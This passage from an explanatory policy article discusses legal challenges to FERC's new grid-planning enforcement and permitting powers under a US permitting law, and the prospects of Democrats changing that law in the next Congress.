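A lawsuit does not necessarily stop a rule. FERC's 2011 order on regional planning stayed in force for the three years before an appeals court upheld it. But companies may hesitate to spend money on plans that a judge could cancel.

States could resist by challenging FERC's permits or how it divides costs. Law360's *Permitting Bill Gives FERC A Bigger Enforcement Hammer* reported that experts considered the introduced bill unprecedented in extending FERC enforcement to grid planning, because states had traditionally overseen that work. Utilities have more reason than states to fight this part of the law, since an investigation begins only when a state asks for one.

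FERC's new permitting power might also make states more cooperative. Hartman expects it to push state regulators to approve projects before FERC approves a different route. Christiansen calls it the "Sword of Damocles provision" because established utilities will know that a competitor could come in with a FERC permit. If they are right, the power could speed up some lines even if FERC never uses it. But when voters strongly oppose a line, a state commission may still prefer to reject it and let FERC take the blame.

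### Changes in the next Congress

The first change could come before the new Congress opens, if the House votes on December 8 to pass S. 5848, the exemption for communications data centers.

Two Democrats who opposed BAAJA have said they will seek bigger changes in 2027. Sen. Jeff Merkley, who will lead the Senate environment committee, told reporters on December 1 that "we can put a much better deal forward." Huffman, who will lead the House Natural Resources Committee, made a similar promise. According to Groetzinger, Huffman has proposed ending the "forever permits," restoring judges' power to stop illegal projects and requiring a full review of data centers on public land. His proposals also cover tribal rights and the science behind endangered species decisions.

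Geman thought such changes were very unlikely to become law in 2027. Trump could veto them, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Only 176 representatives and 33 senators voted against BAAJA. The Democrats are also divided. Sen. Brian Schatz, who will be the majority whip, voted for the law and called the dispute "just a family fight."

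Smaller changes have a better chance. Congress has to pass spending bills every year, and Democrats could use them to add staff at FERC or the wildlife agencies. Some Republicans who support faster permits might also want the extra staff. Committee leaders can also question officials about missed deadlines and unanswered solar applications without passing a bill.

A larger rewrite probably could not happen before 2029, and then only if Democrats win the White House and keep Congress. By then agencies will have granted two years of permits under the new rules, and developers will have relied on them to borrow and build. Taking away the permits' protection could therefore be expensive, even if Congress wanted to do it.
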